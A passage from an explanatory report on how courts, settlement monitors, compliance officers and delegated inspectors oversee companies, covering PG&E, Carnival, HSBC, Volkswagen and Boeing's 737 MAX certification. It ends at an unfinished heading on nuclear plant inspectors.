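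The worker who found the fire radioed twice that the tree had started it. Nine weeks later, he testified in Alsup's court that lightning might have started it. Weather records showed clear skies for at least a week before the fire, and the state fire agency later confirmed that the tree was the cause. While the fire was still burning, PG&E announced new settings that cut the power faster when something disturbs a line. Alsup thought these settings would have prevented the fire, and asked why the company needed a catastrophe before it adopted them.

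By the end of probation, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires in five years, which killed 113 people and burned 23,956 structures, according to Alsup's final comments. KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* puts the deaths at 111. Alsup estimated that the company would need at least seven more years to catch up on its tree work. He had come to fear that PG&E should be split into at least two utilities, one of them serving the areas with the highest fire risk.

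Some victims asked the judge to extend the probation. He thought the law probably didn't allow it, but at a hearing on January 3, 2022 he invited prosecutors to request an extension anyway. ABC10 reported that they declined, and the term expired on January 25. PG&E also met the statutory requirements for a state safety certificate and received one.

### Carnival's ships

In 2013 an engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* saw crew members handling oily bilge water in a way meant to defeat the ship's pollution monitors. Supervisors condoned it. He took photographs, resigned and told the British maritime authorities. Investigators found similar violations going back to at least 2005, and similar practices on four other ships. In December 2016 Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including falsifying records and obstructing justice.

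Carnival had already pleaded guilty in 2002 to falsifying records to hide pollution from six ships, and the court had put it on probation with a compliance plan. According to the Court Appointed Monitor (2018), that plan still applied to the *Caribbean Princess* when the new crimes began.

The new probation started in April 2017 and covered 75 ships by the end of its first year. The monitor, a lawyer named Steven Solow, had been Carnival's first choice by far. But according to the *Government's Final Status Report* (2022), Carnival tried to restrict him as soon as he had the job. It drafted contracts that defined his and the auditor's tasks narrowly, tried to limit his budget and ship visits, and asked to see audits in advance. Prosecutors and Seitz had to settle these disputes. In a closing letter, the Court Appointed Monitor (2022) says Carnival's leaders took about two years to move from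 opposing him to accepting at least some of his findings.

In his first annual report, he said he knew of no ship that had repeated the original crime. But he also listed more than 800 incidents, and Carnival's ships had illegally discharged more than half a million gallons of treated sewage, oil, food waste and other waste, according to the Miami Herald. Travel Weekly's *Details emerge in Carnival Corp.'s environmental-compliance case* notes that Carnival itself had reported most or all of the violations under the compliance plan. We therefore can't tell from the total whether the ships polluted more than before or the company had just started counting.

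In other cases the company acted only after an outsider got involved. Its engineers had warned that plastic and other rubbish was getting into the food waste that ships discharge at sea, but managers ignored the warning until the auditor's staff looked inside the tanks. Over five years the auditor carried out 151 ship audits and 31 audits on shore, and recorded 1,011 findings, all but twenty of which had been resolved by the end.

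### Cleaning up before the inspectors arrive

From June 2017, Carnival secretly sent teams aboard ships shortly before audits to find and fix environmental problems. Cruise Passenger's *Judge threatens to ban Carnival ships from US ports over pollution allegations* quotes an email from AIDA, a German cruise line that Carnival owns, about going aboard a week early to "manage issues before the audits and avoid findings". Seitz told the company to stop in December 2017. Within days it began a second secret programme of ship visits, which even the manager in charge of the compliance plan didn't know about. Those visits continued until March 2018.

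An auditor visits some ships to learn about all of them, so fixing a ship just before its inspection can hide problems in the rest of the fleet. Suppose 40% of the 75 ships have a faulty pollution filter, and the auditor visits 31 different ships in a year, which is roughly how many audits Carnival had. Without preparation, the auditor finds about 12 faulty filters and suspects that many other ships have the same problem. If a team replaces those 12 filters first, the auditor finds nothing wrong, about 18 unvisited ships still have faulty filters, and nobody asks why so many failed.

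Unannounced visits are the obvious remedy, but Carnival said security rules made them impossible. Another option is to make the company share what its teams find. Carnival admitted keeping both its teams' visits and their findings from the monitor and auditor. If it had given them a list of every fault the teams had fixed, the teams' visits would have added to the evidence instead of spoiling it.

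Carnival also tried to narrow the definition of a "major non-conformity", the auditor's category for the worst problems. It wanted to exclude any problem that its own staff had found and fixed, and any broken equipment that had a working backup. Prosecutors, the Coast Guard, the monitor and the auditor all rejected this and suggested that the company ask the court. Instead, a senior official who had retired from the Coast Guard contacted his former colleagues there for support.

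The EPA's Audit Policy is also more lenient with companies that find their own faults, but the EPA lowers the fine and still records the violation. Carnival's definition would have removed the fault from the count of major problems, and a reader of the audits might not have noticed that the same thing kept breaking.

### Getting the attention of Carnival's leaders

In March 2019 the probation office asked Seitz to revoke Carnival's probation. At a hearing in April, which neither the chairman nor the chief executive attended, she said she was considering banning the company's ships from US ports. Both attended in June on her orders, and Carnival admitted six violations. These included the secret visits, falsified training records on two ships and the dumping of plastic in Bahamian waters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*.

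Besides the $20 million penalty, the settlement required a new chief compliance officer, a board member with compliance experience and 15 more audits a year. If Carnival missed its deadlines for reorganising, it could owe up to $10 million a day, so a three-day delay could cost more than the penalty. A daily charge that large is harder to dismiss as a cost of business than a single fine, especially since the company can stop it by complying.

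Seitz says Carnival's leaders became personally involved only after she threatened to close the ports. She doesn't regard that as a practical tool for most cases, and closing them would have hurt many employees who had done nothing wrong. She also made the chairman, chief executive and other senior officers attend her regular hearings, let employees and reporters listen by telephone, and published the monitor's reports.

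Monitors' reports usually stay confidential, partly because people worry that employees won't talk freely if the public can read them. But employees seemed more willing to talk to Solow once his reports were public, since he protected their identities and they could see that their complaints were reaching the court. This is one monitor's impression, but he would have had good reason to notice if people had stopped talking.

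The second admission of guilt concerned Carnival's internal investigators. The compliance plan required an independent office to investigate incidents, but managers limited what it could look into and delayed or influenced its draft reports. In at least one case, the office invited an executive to comment on a draft about allegations against that executive. In October 2021 the monitor and auditor told Seitz that the real obstacle was a culture of avoiding unwelcome information, including among top leaders.

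In January 2022 Carnival pleaded guilty to this violation and paid another $1 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation* says the investigators would now report to a committee of the board and could open investigations on their own. The chairman and chief executive had signed a statement of facts that included the finding about leaders, but when Seitz asked if they agreed with the finding, they tried to treat it as the monitor's opinion.

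The chairman may have sincerely believed it. A few months earlier, he had told the court that anyone who spent two days on a new ship, the *Mardi Gras*, would see how open and caring its staff were. A company investigation later found that crew members on the ship had worked day and night bagging treated sewage waste by hand in a room that reached 100°F, and once had to leave it because of unsafe levels of hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas. A crew will behave differently when the chairman comes aboard, so his visit had the same weakness as an announced inspection. The court learned of the conditions because somebody had used the company's hotline and its investigators had followed up.

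### Did probation fail?

Alsup judged probation by whether it had rehabilitated PG&E, and on that measure it failed. His verdict carries some weight because he was assessing his own work. Probation may still have exposed some failures that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The wildfires were public, and state investigators would have looked for their causes anyway. But without Filip's inspections and Alsup's questions, the public might not have learned how many trees the contractors missed, how much of the work was in the wrong places, or that PG&E had loosened its rules for cutting the power.

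The reply is stronger for Carnival, because a discharge at sea leaves little for outsiders to find. Still, probation doesn't guarantee that crimes will be discovered. The crimes on the *Caribbean Princess* began under the earlier compliance plan and continued for about eight years, until an engineer reported them. Much of the best information under the later probation also came from employees. The court added someone outside the company whom they could tell, and a judge who could make the chairman listen.

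It is harder to know how much the companies changed because of probation. Prosecutors say Carnival's reforms would never have happened without the two revocation cases. They brought the original prosecution, so they have an interest in believing this, but several of the main reforms were terms of the two settlements, which supports their claim.

Solow's expert also surveyed Carnival's employees about its compliance culture, first in 2018 and 2019 and again in 2021. The scores improved, but the company remained at the second-lowest of five levels, which the expert called "apathetic". One cruise line had left the probation because its ships no longer stopped at US ports. Seitz reports that its culture seemed to get worse while the supervised lines improved. She rightly calls this inconclusive, because that line may have had other troubles and a survey measures what employees think, not what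 ships discharge into the sea. It is still the closest thing in either case to a comparison with no probation.

No such comparison exists for PG&E. Alsup had pressed for the 2019 power shutoffs, which probably prevented fires, but the company might have begun the shutoffs after the Camp Fire anyway. He did require PG&E to hire inspectors, but thirty people could do little about a backlog of that size. His final comments are almost entirely about power lines, so they offer little evidence of whether probation made the gas pipelines safer.

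Even real improvements may fade when court supervision ends. Carnival's earlier compliance plan ended in August 2006, and an employee who worked under both plans told the court that the company then "took their foot off the gas". Its chief maritime officer admitted that managers on shore had lost focus on environmental issues. Near the end of the second probation, employees worried that this would happen again. California made some provision for this at PG&E. According to the Independent Safety Monitor's *ISM Status Update Report* (2023), the state's utility regulator approved a new monitor after Filip's final report, so that outside checks could continue without a criminal sentence.

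## How do monitors appointed under settlements work, and do they change companies?

Judges backed Filip and Solow, but most settlement monitors report only to the company and the prosecutors, usually in private, which makes their work harder to assess. In the best study so far, large companies committed roughly a fifth fewer violations while a monitor was on site, then returned to their old rate after the monitor left. The cases of HSBC, a British bank, and Volkswagen, a German carmaker, help explain what monitors do during their appointments and why the public hears so little about it.

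### From the decision to the final certificate

While negotiating a settlement, prosecutors decide whether the company needs a monitor. In the Criminal Division, Galeotti requires them to consider how likely the company is to repeat a crime that significantly harms US interests, how closely a regulator already oversees it, how good its compliance programme is, and whether it has tested that programme. They may never impose a monitor as a punishment. A company is more likely to avoid a monitor if it disciplines the staff responsible, hires outside experts and tests its new controls before signing the settlement. An active regulator also makes a monitor less likely, unless the company has a history of committing crimes under that regulator's supervision.

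After signing the settlement, the company has about 20 business days to nominate its candidates, and the two sides aim to finish the selection within 60. Each candidate certifies that they have no stake in the company and haven't worked for it in the past two years. The prosecutors on the case recommend one candidate to a standing committee, which includes an ethics official. The head of the Criminal Division then reviews the committee's choice, and the deputy attorney general's office makes the final decision. If the company seems unwilling or unable to find acceptable people, prosecutors can give it a list of candidates.

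The monitor then writes a work plan. At a bank that failed to stop money laundering, for example, the plan might name the branches to visit, the staff to interview and the kinds of payment to test. Under Galeotti's rules, the first plan must come with a budget for the whole monitorship, including the size of the monitor's team and the hours it expects to work. Some of the testing requires specialists. The law firm Jenner & Block mentions forensic firms that analyse a financial institution's data and test individual transactions.

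The settlement determines how much power the monitor has, and some monitors can only advise. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) describes a monitor with much stronger powers, appointed in 2005 when the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb settled a securities fraud case. He could require any step he thought necessary for the company to comply with the agreement, and senior managers could review his quarterly reports only after prosecutors had. He also uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, after which the chief executive lost his job.

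In the first report, the monitor describes problems and recommends changes. The company can reject them, but Morford wanted it to decide well before the agreement expires. He also left the design of the compliance programme to the company, since a monitor doesn't answer to its shareholders. Galeotti reminds prosecutors that an outsider may misunderstand the business, so a company that objects to a proposal may not be resisting reform.

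Follow-up reviews test whether the changes work. A monitor can easily confirm that a bank has issued a new rule on suspicious payments, but finding out whether branch staff follow it takes much longer. At the end of the monitorship, the monitor may have to certify that the compliance programme is effective. Prosecutors can usually extend the monitorship if the company isn't ready, or end it early if, for example, the company has left the line of business in which it committed the crime.

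Such a certificate is harder to prove false than a claim to have inspected every weld, because it gives the monitor's opinion that the programme can prevent and detect crimes. That opinion could be reasonable even if someone at the company is committing a crime.

### Justice Department policy since 2008

Before 2008, prosecutors had few rules for choosing monitors. When they picked candidates themselves, they generally relied on people they knew or on colleagues' recommendations (Larence, *Corporate Crime*, GAO testimony to Congress, 2009). The practice drew public criticism when it emerged that John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, would earn between $28 million and $52 million from an 18-month monitorship (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors Congress Remains Skeptical*, 2008). The Justice Department released Morford's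 memorandum on the eve of a congressional hearing where Ashcroft was due to testify (WilmerHale, *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors*, 2008).

Morford barred senior prosecutors from choosing a monitor alone. Each office had to set up a committee to consider candidates, at least three if possible, and the deputy attorney general's office had to approve the choice. *Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Breuer, 2009) added a procedure for the Criminal Division.

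Morford was less clear about which companies need a monitor, and his successors have disagreed about this. In 2018 Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, wrote that many settlements wouldn't need one. Boeing's 2021 agreement, from this period, had no monitor. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco was more favourable to monitors in 2021 and 2022, and told prosecutors to consider one case by case for every company. The procedure for selecting monitors changed less. Polite (2023), in *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, described his version as much the same in substance as Benczkowski's.

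Galeotti's memorandum of May 2025 replaced Polite's. It keeps the committee and the chain of approvals, but puts much more emphasis on cost. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists the limits on fees and budgets among the most notable changes, along with compulsory meetings between the company, the monitor and prosecutors at least twice a year. The department also began to review whether all existing monitorships were still necessary, according to Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier*. A company partway through its term might therefore lose its monitor early.

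These rules don't cover every federal prosecutor. US attorneys' offices, which prosecute cases around the country, have a separate policy for selecting monitors (Department of Justice, 2023), and *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) sets out another for antitrust crimes.

### HSBC's unpublished report

HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012. Prosecutors had charged its US bank with failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering, which let drug traffickers launder about $881 million through it. They had also charged the parent company with breaking US sanctions. HSBC admitted the facts and forfeited $1.256 billion, according to the Second Circuit federal appeals court in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017).

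The monitor had to evaluate how well HSBC's group-wide controls kept the bank within the laws on money laundering and sanctions. He also had to check dozens of specific reforms the bank had promised. Under the agreement, his reports would go to the bank and the government and stay private.

Some of his findings became public because the trial judge, John Gleeson, insisted on following the case. Prosecutors had asked him only to accept the charges and pause the 70-day federal deadline for starting a trial. Gleeson replied that a court is not "a potted plant". He approved the agreement on the condition that he could monitor how the parties carried it out, and he ordered quarterly reports.

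In April 2015 prosecutors reported that the monitor had found HSBC to be acting in good faith and making meaningful progress, but moving too slowly in some areas and with a lot still to do to put its written policies into practice. Senior managers in one line of business had failed to cooperate properly with the bank's own compliance reviews. The prosecutors' summary is useful because HSBC had by then been under supervision for more than two years, but it doesn't include how many transactions the monitor tested or how many the bank had handled badly.

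Gleeson then ordered the government to give him the full report, which he at first kept sealed. Later that year Hubert Dean Moore, who had complained about HSBC to the federal consumer finance regulator, wrote to the court suggesting that the report might be relevant to his complaint. In January 2016 Gleeson ruled that the public could read a redacted version, without five of its six appendices. HSBC and the government appealed, and the report stayed sealed during the appeals.

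The appeals court reversed his ruling in July 2017. The public has a presumptive right to see a document filed in court only if it is relevant to something the court has to decide. Gleeson thought the report was relevant to his supervision of the agreement, but the appeals court held that he had no power to supervise it. The Constitution leaves decisions about prosecution to the executive branch, and judges must presume that prosecutors are doing their job properly unless there is evidence of impropriety. The law that let Gleeson stop the clock allowed him to check that the agreement was genuine, but not to supervise it for five years. The report was therefore not relevant to anything he had to decide, so the public had no presumptive right to see it.

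The court left room for a judge to step in if, for example, a whistleblower wrote to the court about misconduct in how the parties were carrying out an agreement. Members of the public could also request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, though the court didn't say whether they would get it. The weakness in this arrangement is that a judge can't ask for the monitor's report without already having evidence that would justify getting involved, and the report is one of the most likely places to find that evidence.

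The government had good reasons for wanting secrecy. It argued that publication would make the monitor less effective and show criminals the weak points in HSBC's controls. But the prosecutors' letter of April 2015 described the bank's progress without identifying any office that failed to check its customers, so a short public summary seems possible even where a full report would be dangerous. Solow's experience at Carnival also contradicts the worry that employees won't talk if reports are public.

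### Volkswagen's monitor and auditor

In the HSBC ruling, the appeals court said that two earlier cases, in which it had treated similar reports as public, were different because civil settlements had given a judge a role in enforcing the terms. The difference can be seen at Volkswagen, where the same man examined the company under both kinds of arrangement.

Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software designed to cheat on US emissions tests. It pleaded guilty to three felonies, and in April 2017 a federal court in Detroit sentenced it to a $2.8 billion penalty and three years of probation with a monitor, according to NAFUSA's *Thompson Report VW Has Work to Do* (2018). The government chose Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, who was also the auditor under separate civil consent decrees with the EPA and California. He submitted three reports as monitor between March 2018 and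 November 2019, none of them for publication. His annual reports as auditor were public, according to Volkswagen's *Independent monitor*.

Thompson's first public audit, in August 2018, found that Volkswagen had only just begun to take the steps needed to prevent another scandal. According to Associated Press' *Monitor urges more openness at Volkswagen in wake of scandal*, the audit also revealed that Volkswagen had blacked out parts of the documents it gave him, citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. Thompson disagreed with some of these claims of privilege. DW's *VW auditor* (2018) reported that the company promised to improve and to discuss the problem with him more often. Thompson had also criticised the company for replacing too few people after the fraud.

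Legal privilege is a serious obstacle for a monitor, because companies often have lawyers investigate a scandal, and much of the best evidence is then in the lawyers' files. Volkswagen had an understandable reason to protect its lawyers' files, because a company that shows a privileged document to an outsider may later have to give it to people who are suing it. The emissions scandal cost Volkswagen more than $33 billion in fines and settlements, according to the Associated Press (2020).

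By late 2018 Volkswagen had redesigned its compliance procedures, and Thompson's team was about to test them. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Still a 'lot of work to do' for VW after diesel scandal*, he said he would have to certify that the programme was effective and could prevent and detect violations of anti-fraud and environmental laws. In October 2019 the company got another 90 days to finish testing and adjusting its reforms.

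On September 14, 2020, Thompson announced that Volkswagen had met its commitments under the plea agreement, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and B&D Team Complete Monitorship*. By then, Volkswagen had introduced or revised nearly 300 internal rules, expanded its whistleblower system and adopted a single code of conduct for all its brands. Thompson said the company was better than it had been three years earlier but would need "continued vigilance". His last audit, in June 2020, found no new violations of the civil settlements.

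The extension suggests that Thompson wasn't prepared to certify the company simply because his time was up. Outsiders have little else by which to judge the certification. The 300 rules show effort, but nobody published the reports that tested whether anyone followed them. The monitorship also excluded Volkswagen's sports-car subsidiary, Porsche, so the certificate doesn't cover conduct there. Volkswagen did get a second outside auditor for three years, under a 2019 settlement with the EPA that protected its eligibility for US government contracts, so outside checks would continue after the first monitor left, as they did at PG&E.

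### Do monitored companies break the law less often?

GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) found that the Justice Department had no way of measuring how deferred and non-prosecution agreements contributed to fighting corporate crime. GAO suggested tracking whether companies carried out the terms, as a rough sign of reform. In December 2010 the department produced its first annual count of agreements that had ended successfully or unsuccessfully, and GAO closed its recommendation. But under this measure, a company that satisfies its monitor and later resumes paying bribes still counts as a success.

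Comparing companies with and without monitors is better, but prosecutors don't assign monitors at random. Gallo and colleagues studied 193 agreements signed by publicly listed companies between 2001 and 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. Companies were more likely to get a monitor if their offences were more severe, and less likely if they had reported their own wrongdoing or had more independent directors.

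This selection can make monitors look useless even if they help. Suppose companies with monitors commit eight violations a year before the settlement and six after, while companies without monitors commit four both before and after. The monitored companies still commit more violations, but the monitors may have prevented two a year. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared how much each group changed. They also matched companies with similar finances, boards and settlement terms, and compared the wording of the agreements.

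Monitored companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than the others while the monitor was on site. Afterwards, violations rose to their earlier level. The comparison is more convincing because the groups had similar violation rates before the settlements and because the improvement stopped when the monitor left. Better managers or stricter settlements at the monitored companies would not obviously explain that timing.

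Monitors probably prevent a modest number of violations. Gallo and colleagues estimate a reduction of 18% to 25%, or 8 to 12 of the 46 violations that an average company committed during the study. The study covers about two decades, and an average agreement lasts 30 months. If violations occur at an even rate, a company would commit about six in that time, and a monitor would prevent slightly more than one. That could still be very worthwhile if the violation prevented is a fraud on the scale of Volkswagen's, but much less so if it is a form filed late.

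Researchers can count only the violations that authorities discover. If regulators look less closely at a company once it has a monitor, its recorded violations will fall even if its conduct stays the same. Gallo and colleagues checked for this using EPA inspections and found no sign that monitored companies were inspected less often. A monitor might also expose violations, as happened at Bristol-Myers Squibb, which would make the study understate the improvement.

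Prosecutors may also know things about a company that no data set contains. They might not impose a monitor on a company whose new chief executive seems sincere, and that company would probably have improved anyway, which would make monitors look less effective than they are. But a company that gets a monitor may also be under more pressure from its investors, which could explain some of its improvement. The department's policy changes reduce this problem a little, since two similar companies could get different treatment depending on who was in office when they settled. Gallo and colleagues also estimate that hidden differences are unlikely to have distorted their results much.

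Another difficulty is deciding which violations to count. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of settlements rather than monitors, compared companies that got deferred or non-prosecution agreements with those that pleaded guilty. The companies with agreements had fewer later crimes and less accounting misconduct, but more regulatory violations. Gallo and colleagues combine many kinds of violation, from bribery to breaches of employment law, so their average could hide similar differences.

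### Cost, favouritism and expertise

Companies complain most often about cost. Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitor costs a company about 2% of its net income. They also found a lasting decline in the number of patents monitored companies produced, perhaps because managers had become more cautious. More than half of 13 companies GAO interviewed had concerns about their monitor's cost, scope or amount of work. Some didn't know they could raise these with the Justice Department, or were reluctant to. Thirteen companies are too few to generalise from, and each had an interest in a cheaper monitor.

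Supporters can reply that the company's own crime made the expense necessary, and that most of the people who benefit from fewer violations are outside the company. Nobody has fully weighed the costs against the benefits. But the median penalty in the 193 agreements was $17 million, so a monitor on the terms Ashcroft received would have cost more than the typical fine. Galeotti's requirement that the cost be proportionate to the crime is sensible in such cases. A tight budget is riskier when a monitor finds something unexpected, because the extra work then needs the Criminal Division's written approval.

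The suspicion of cronyism also has some basis. Larence reported that 23 of the 42 people who had served as monitors by 2009 had previously worked for the Justice Department. Thompson himself, as deputy attorney general, had written a 2003 memorandum on corporate prosecutions, after which monitors became more common. But on average the former officials had left the department 13 years before their appointments, and some companies preferred them for their experience. Larence also found that prosecutors followed Morford's rules in all four appointments completed since he issued them. The records were poor, though. In one case nobody wrote down who reviewed the candidates, and in another the deputy attorney general gave approval by telephone. The department began keeping proper records in August 2009.

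Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, argues that former prosecutors may also lack the right knowledge. In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, February 2026), she notes that most monitors are lawyers, even where the failure was in engineering, finance or the way an organisation behaves, and recommends teams with a mixture of skills. Morford made a similar point in 2008, writing that accountants, scientists or compliance experts might suit some cases better.

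One reply is that the monitor only leads the team and can hire specialists. Volkswagen's monitor had a deputy for emissions and the environment, but he too came from a law firm. Another reply is that many corporate crimes aren't technically complicated. A lawyer is well qualified to find out why an engineer who knew about illegal software didn't report it, or why a manager ignored the report. But a lawyer can't tell from interviews whether next year's engine software is also illegal, so somebody on the team has to be able to test it.

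Martinez is most concerned that the effects fade. If a bad corporate culture caused the crime, she argues, new procedures won't be enough, and companies may comply only while the monitor is there. Gallo and colleagues looked for cultural change in how executives talked about ethics and compliance when answering questions on investor calls. Their talk improved during the monitorship and then reverted, as the violations did. Executives know that investors and prosecutors may be listening, so their answers are better evidence of how they wanted to sound than of what their employees believed.

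A temporary drop in violations still has some value. The improvement in how executives talked lasted longer at companies whose monitors had done similar work before or stayed longer. Longer stays may not have caused this, but Morford advised longer terms for companies with worse problems, so one might have expected the opposite pattern. This is a reason for the department to be cautious in reviewing existing monitorships, because ending one early saves the company money immediately but may also remove the part of the monitor's work most likely to last.

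## What happens when the people who check work inside the company?

Monitors eventually leave, but some people who check companies work inside them permanently. Compliance officers answer to the company's managers or board. Boeing employs some engineers who certify its aircraft on behalf of the FAA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at US nuclear power plants, and they answer to one of its regional offices. All of these people can see much more than a visitor would. People in these positions came across important warning signs before the 737 MAX crashes and before workers found a hole in a reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Either they didn't pass the warnings on, or the regulator had them and failed to connect them.

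### Compliance officers and their certificates

A compliance officer may have to investigate the executives who set the officer's pay. This is why the US sentencing guidelines call for the officer to have direct access to the board and to report to it on the compliance programme, typically at least once a year. Regular meetings are safer for the officer than emergency ones, because a sudden request to see the board warns the executives that something is wrong.

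A compliance officer with access to the board can still be fired. European data protection law bars companies from dismissing or penalising one kind of compliance officer, the data protection officer, for doing the job. US law has no general rule like this, although whistleblower laws protect employees who report certain offences. The European rule has limits, since a company can often find another reason to dismiss an officer, such as a reorganisation.

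US prosecutors have tried to give compliance officers more influence by having them certify that their company's compliance programme is effective. These certifications are now standard in Criminal Division settlements. In March 2022 Kenneth Polite, then head of the division, said he had asked prosecutors to consider requiring both the chief executive and the chief compliance officer to sign one at the end of a settlement. If the company had been reporting on itself, they might also have to certify that its reports were true and complete. The commodities company Glencore accepted such a requirement that May.

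A compliance officer who must sign a certificate in three years can tell the chief executive today that they won't sign until the company fixes its payment controls. Some compliance officers worried that the certificate would instead make them personally liable for other people's crimes. It may also reward ignorance, because a false certificate is generally a crime only if the signer knows it is false. An officer who never tests the controls may therefore be safer than one who tests them and finds a problem. It is hard to tell how much the certificates have changed companies, because they come with settlements that also require other reforms.

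The officer also has to find out about the problem. At Carnival, the manager in charge of the compliance plan didn't know about the second programme of secret ship visits. *Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024) studies failures at companies ranging from Lehman Brothers to Boeing, and attributes some of them to executives who never committed to a culture of compliance. A compliance officer can do little about that, because those executives are the officer's bosses.

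### Boeing employees who certify for the FAA

The FAA must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years it has delegated some of the approval work to people in the industry, who often know the aircraft better than officials do. Regulators in other countries also delegate. The fullest account of how this worked on the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Only the committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but they relied heavily on Boeing's internal documents and on reviews by other bodies.

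Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, some of them company employees and others independent consultants. Each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a company instead, and an experienced company can choose and manage the people who do the work. Boeing had about 1,500 of these people, called "authorized representatives", who ran tests and inspections and decided whether parts of a design met the FAA's rules. The FAA would review their work according to risk, and its own engineers would handle new or safety-critical features.

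An international team of regulators that reviewed the certification found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. There were about 60 representatives for each engineer, and the engineers had certification work of their own. The FAA also delegated more as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the safety documents for the MCAS flight-control software but later delegated those too.

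The new programme also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's experts. This spared the experts many routine questions, but it meant that Boeing could settle a representative's doubts before the FAA heard about them. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't make decisions the way the FAA would, and he thought that check had disappeared.

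### What the representatives knew about MCAS

The criminal case against Boeing concerned two of its technical pilots, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that several authorized representatives also knew things about MCAS that the FAA didn't.

In 2013 Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and a representative approved this. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee pointed out that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use.

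Boeing also used a simulator to test how a pilot would respond if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react, and judged the result "catastrophic". This should have cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how quickly airline pilots would respond. Several representatives knew about the test between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA. No rule specifically required them to.

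In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft's trim, a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing investigated, found that the software didn't violate any requirement, and made minor adjustments. Another representative asked how faulty sensor data would affect MCAS, and colleagues largely dismissed the question. Neither concern reached the FAA. Both problems contributed to the crashes. On the flight in Indonesia, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

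Some of these representatives did part of their job well by noticing a problem and raising it with colleagues. The colleagues had an answer, and the matter ended there. But Boeing was mostly asking whether the design broke a rule, while an FAA engineer who heard the same concern could also have asked whether the rule was good enough.

Some information reached the FAA, but not the people who needed it most. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more control over the aircraft, but didn't notify the FAA office that oversaw its representatives. The agency's test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected tests they took part in, but they didn't tell other FAA offices. Around the same time, the office responsible for pilot training let Boeing remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. That office didn't know the software had become more powerful.

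The committee argues that better communication might have prevented the crashes. The international reviewers also thought that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have seen the danger. But the FAA's test pilots had part of the information and apparently didn't realise how much it mattered to their colleagues. Direct communication between Boeing's representatives and the agency would have helped only if someone at the agency understood the warning.

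### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of certification work on the 737 MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", most of them more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. That figure is reassuring about the training, but it doesn't measure whether employees were afraid to report.

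More than 520 people took part, roughly a third of Boeing's representatives if it had about 1,500 at the time. They may not have been typical, but 39% of 520 is about 200 people, which would be about one representative in seven even if nobody else had felt pressure. The survey didn't measure how often pressure led to a bad decision. Some of the complaints were about workload and tight schedules, which can affect an engineer's judgment even if no manager asks for a particular answer.

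FAA investigations before a 2015 settlement with Boeing had already found that Boeing employees who should have represented the agency were representing the company instead. The settlement barred the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit from advocating for Boeing. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms. The FAA could also remove individual representatives, but it rarely did. The agency took more than three years to remove one engineer whose work had worried it under the old system.

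### Delegation since the crashes

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the representatives manufacturers choose and give them advisers from its own staff. Companies may not stop representatives from talking to the FAA, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties. The law also limits the FAA's ability to delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Under these rules, the ten-second simulator test for the 737 MAX would have been much harder to overlook.

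The same law required a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture and its certification unit. The panel reported in February 2024, a few weeks after the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft. It found that Boeing had reorganised the unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But managers could still punish representatives through their salaries and through the rankings that determine who loses work first in a downturn. Engineers who think they will lose a pay rise for calling the FAA are less likely to use their legal right to do so. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture.

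Delegation has continued, with more limits. The FAA itself issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX from 2019 and each new 787 from 2022. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. One advantage is that the FAA can compare the problems it finds in its own weeks with those Boeing finds in the others. A large gap would suggest that one of them was missing problems.

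### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

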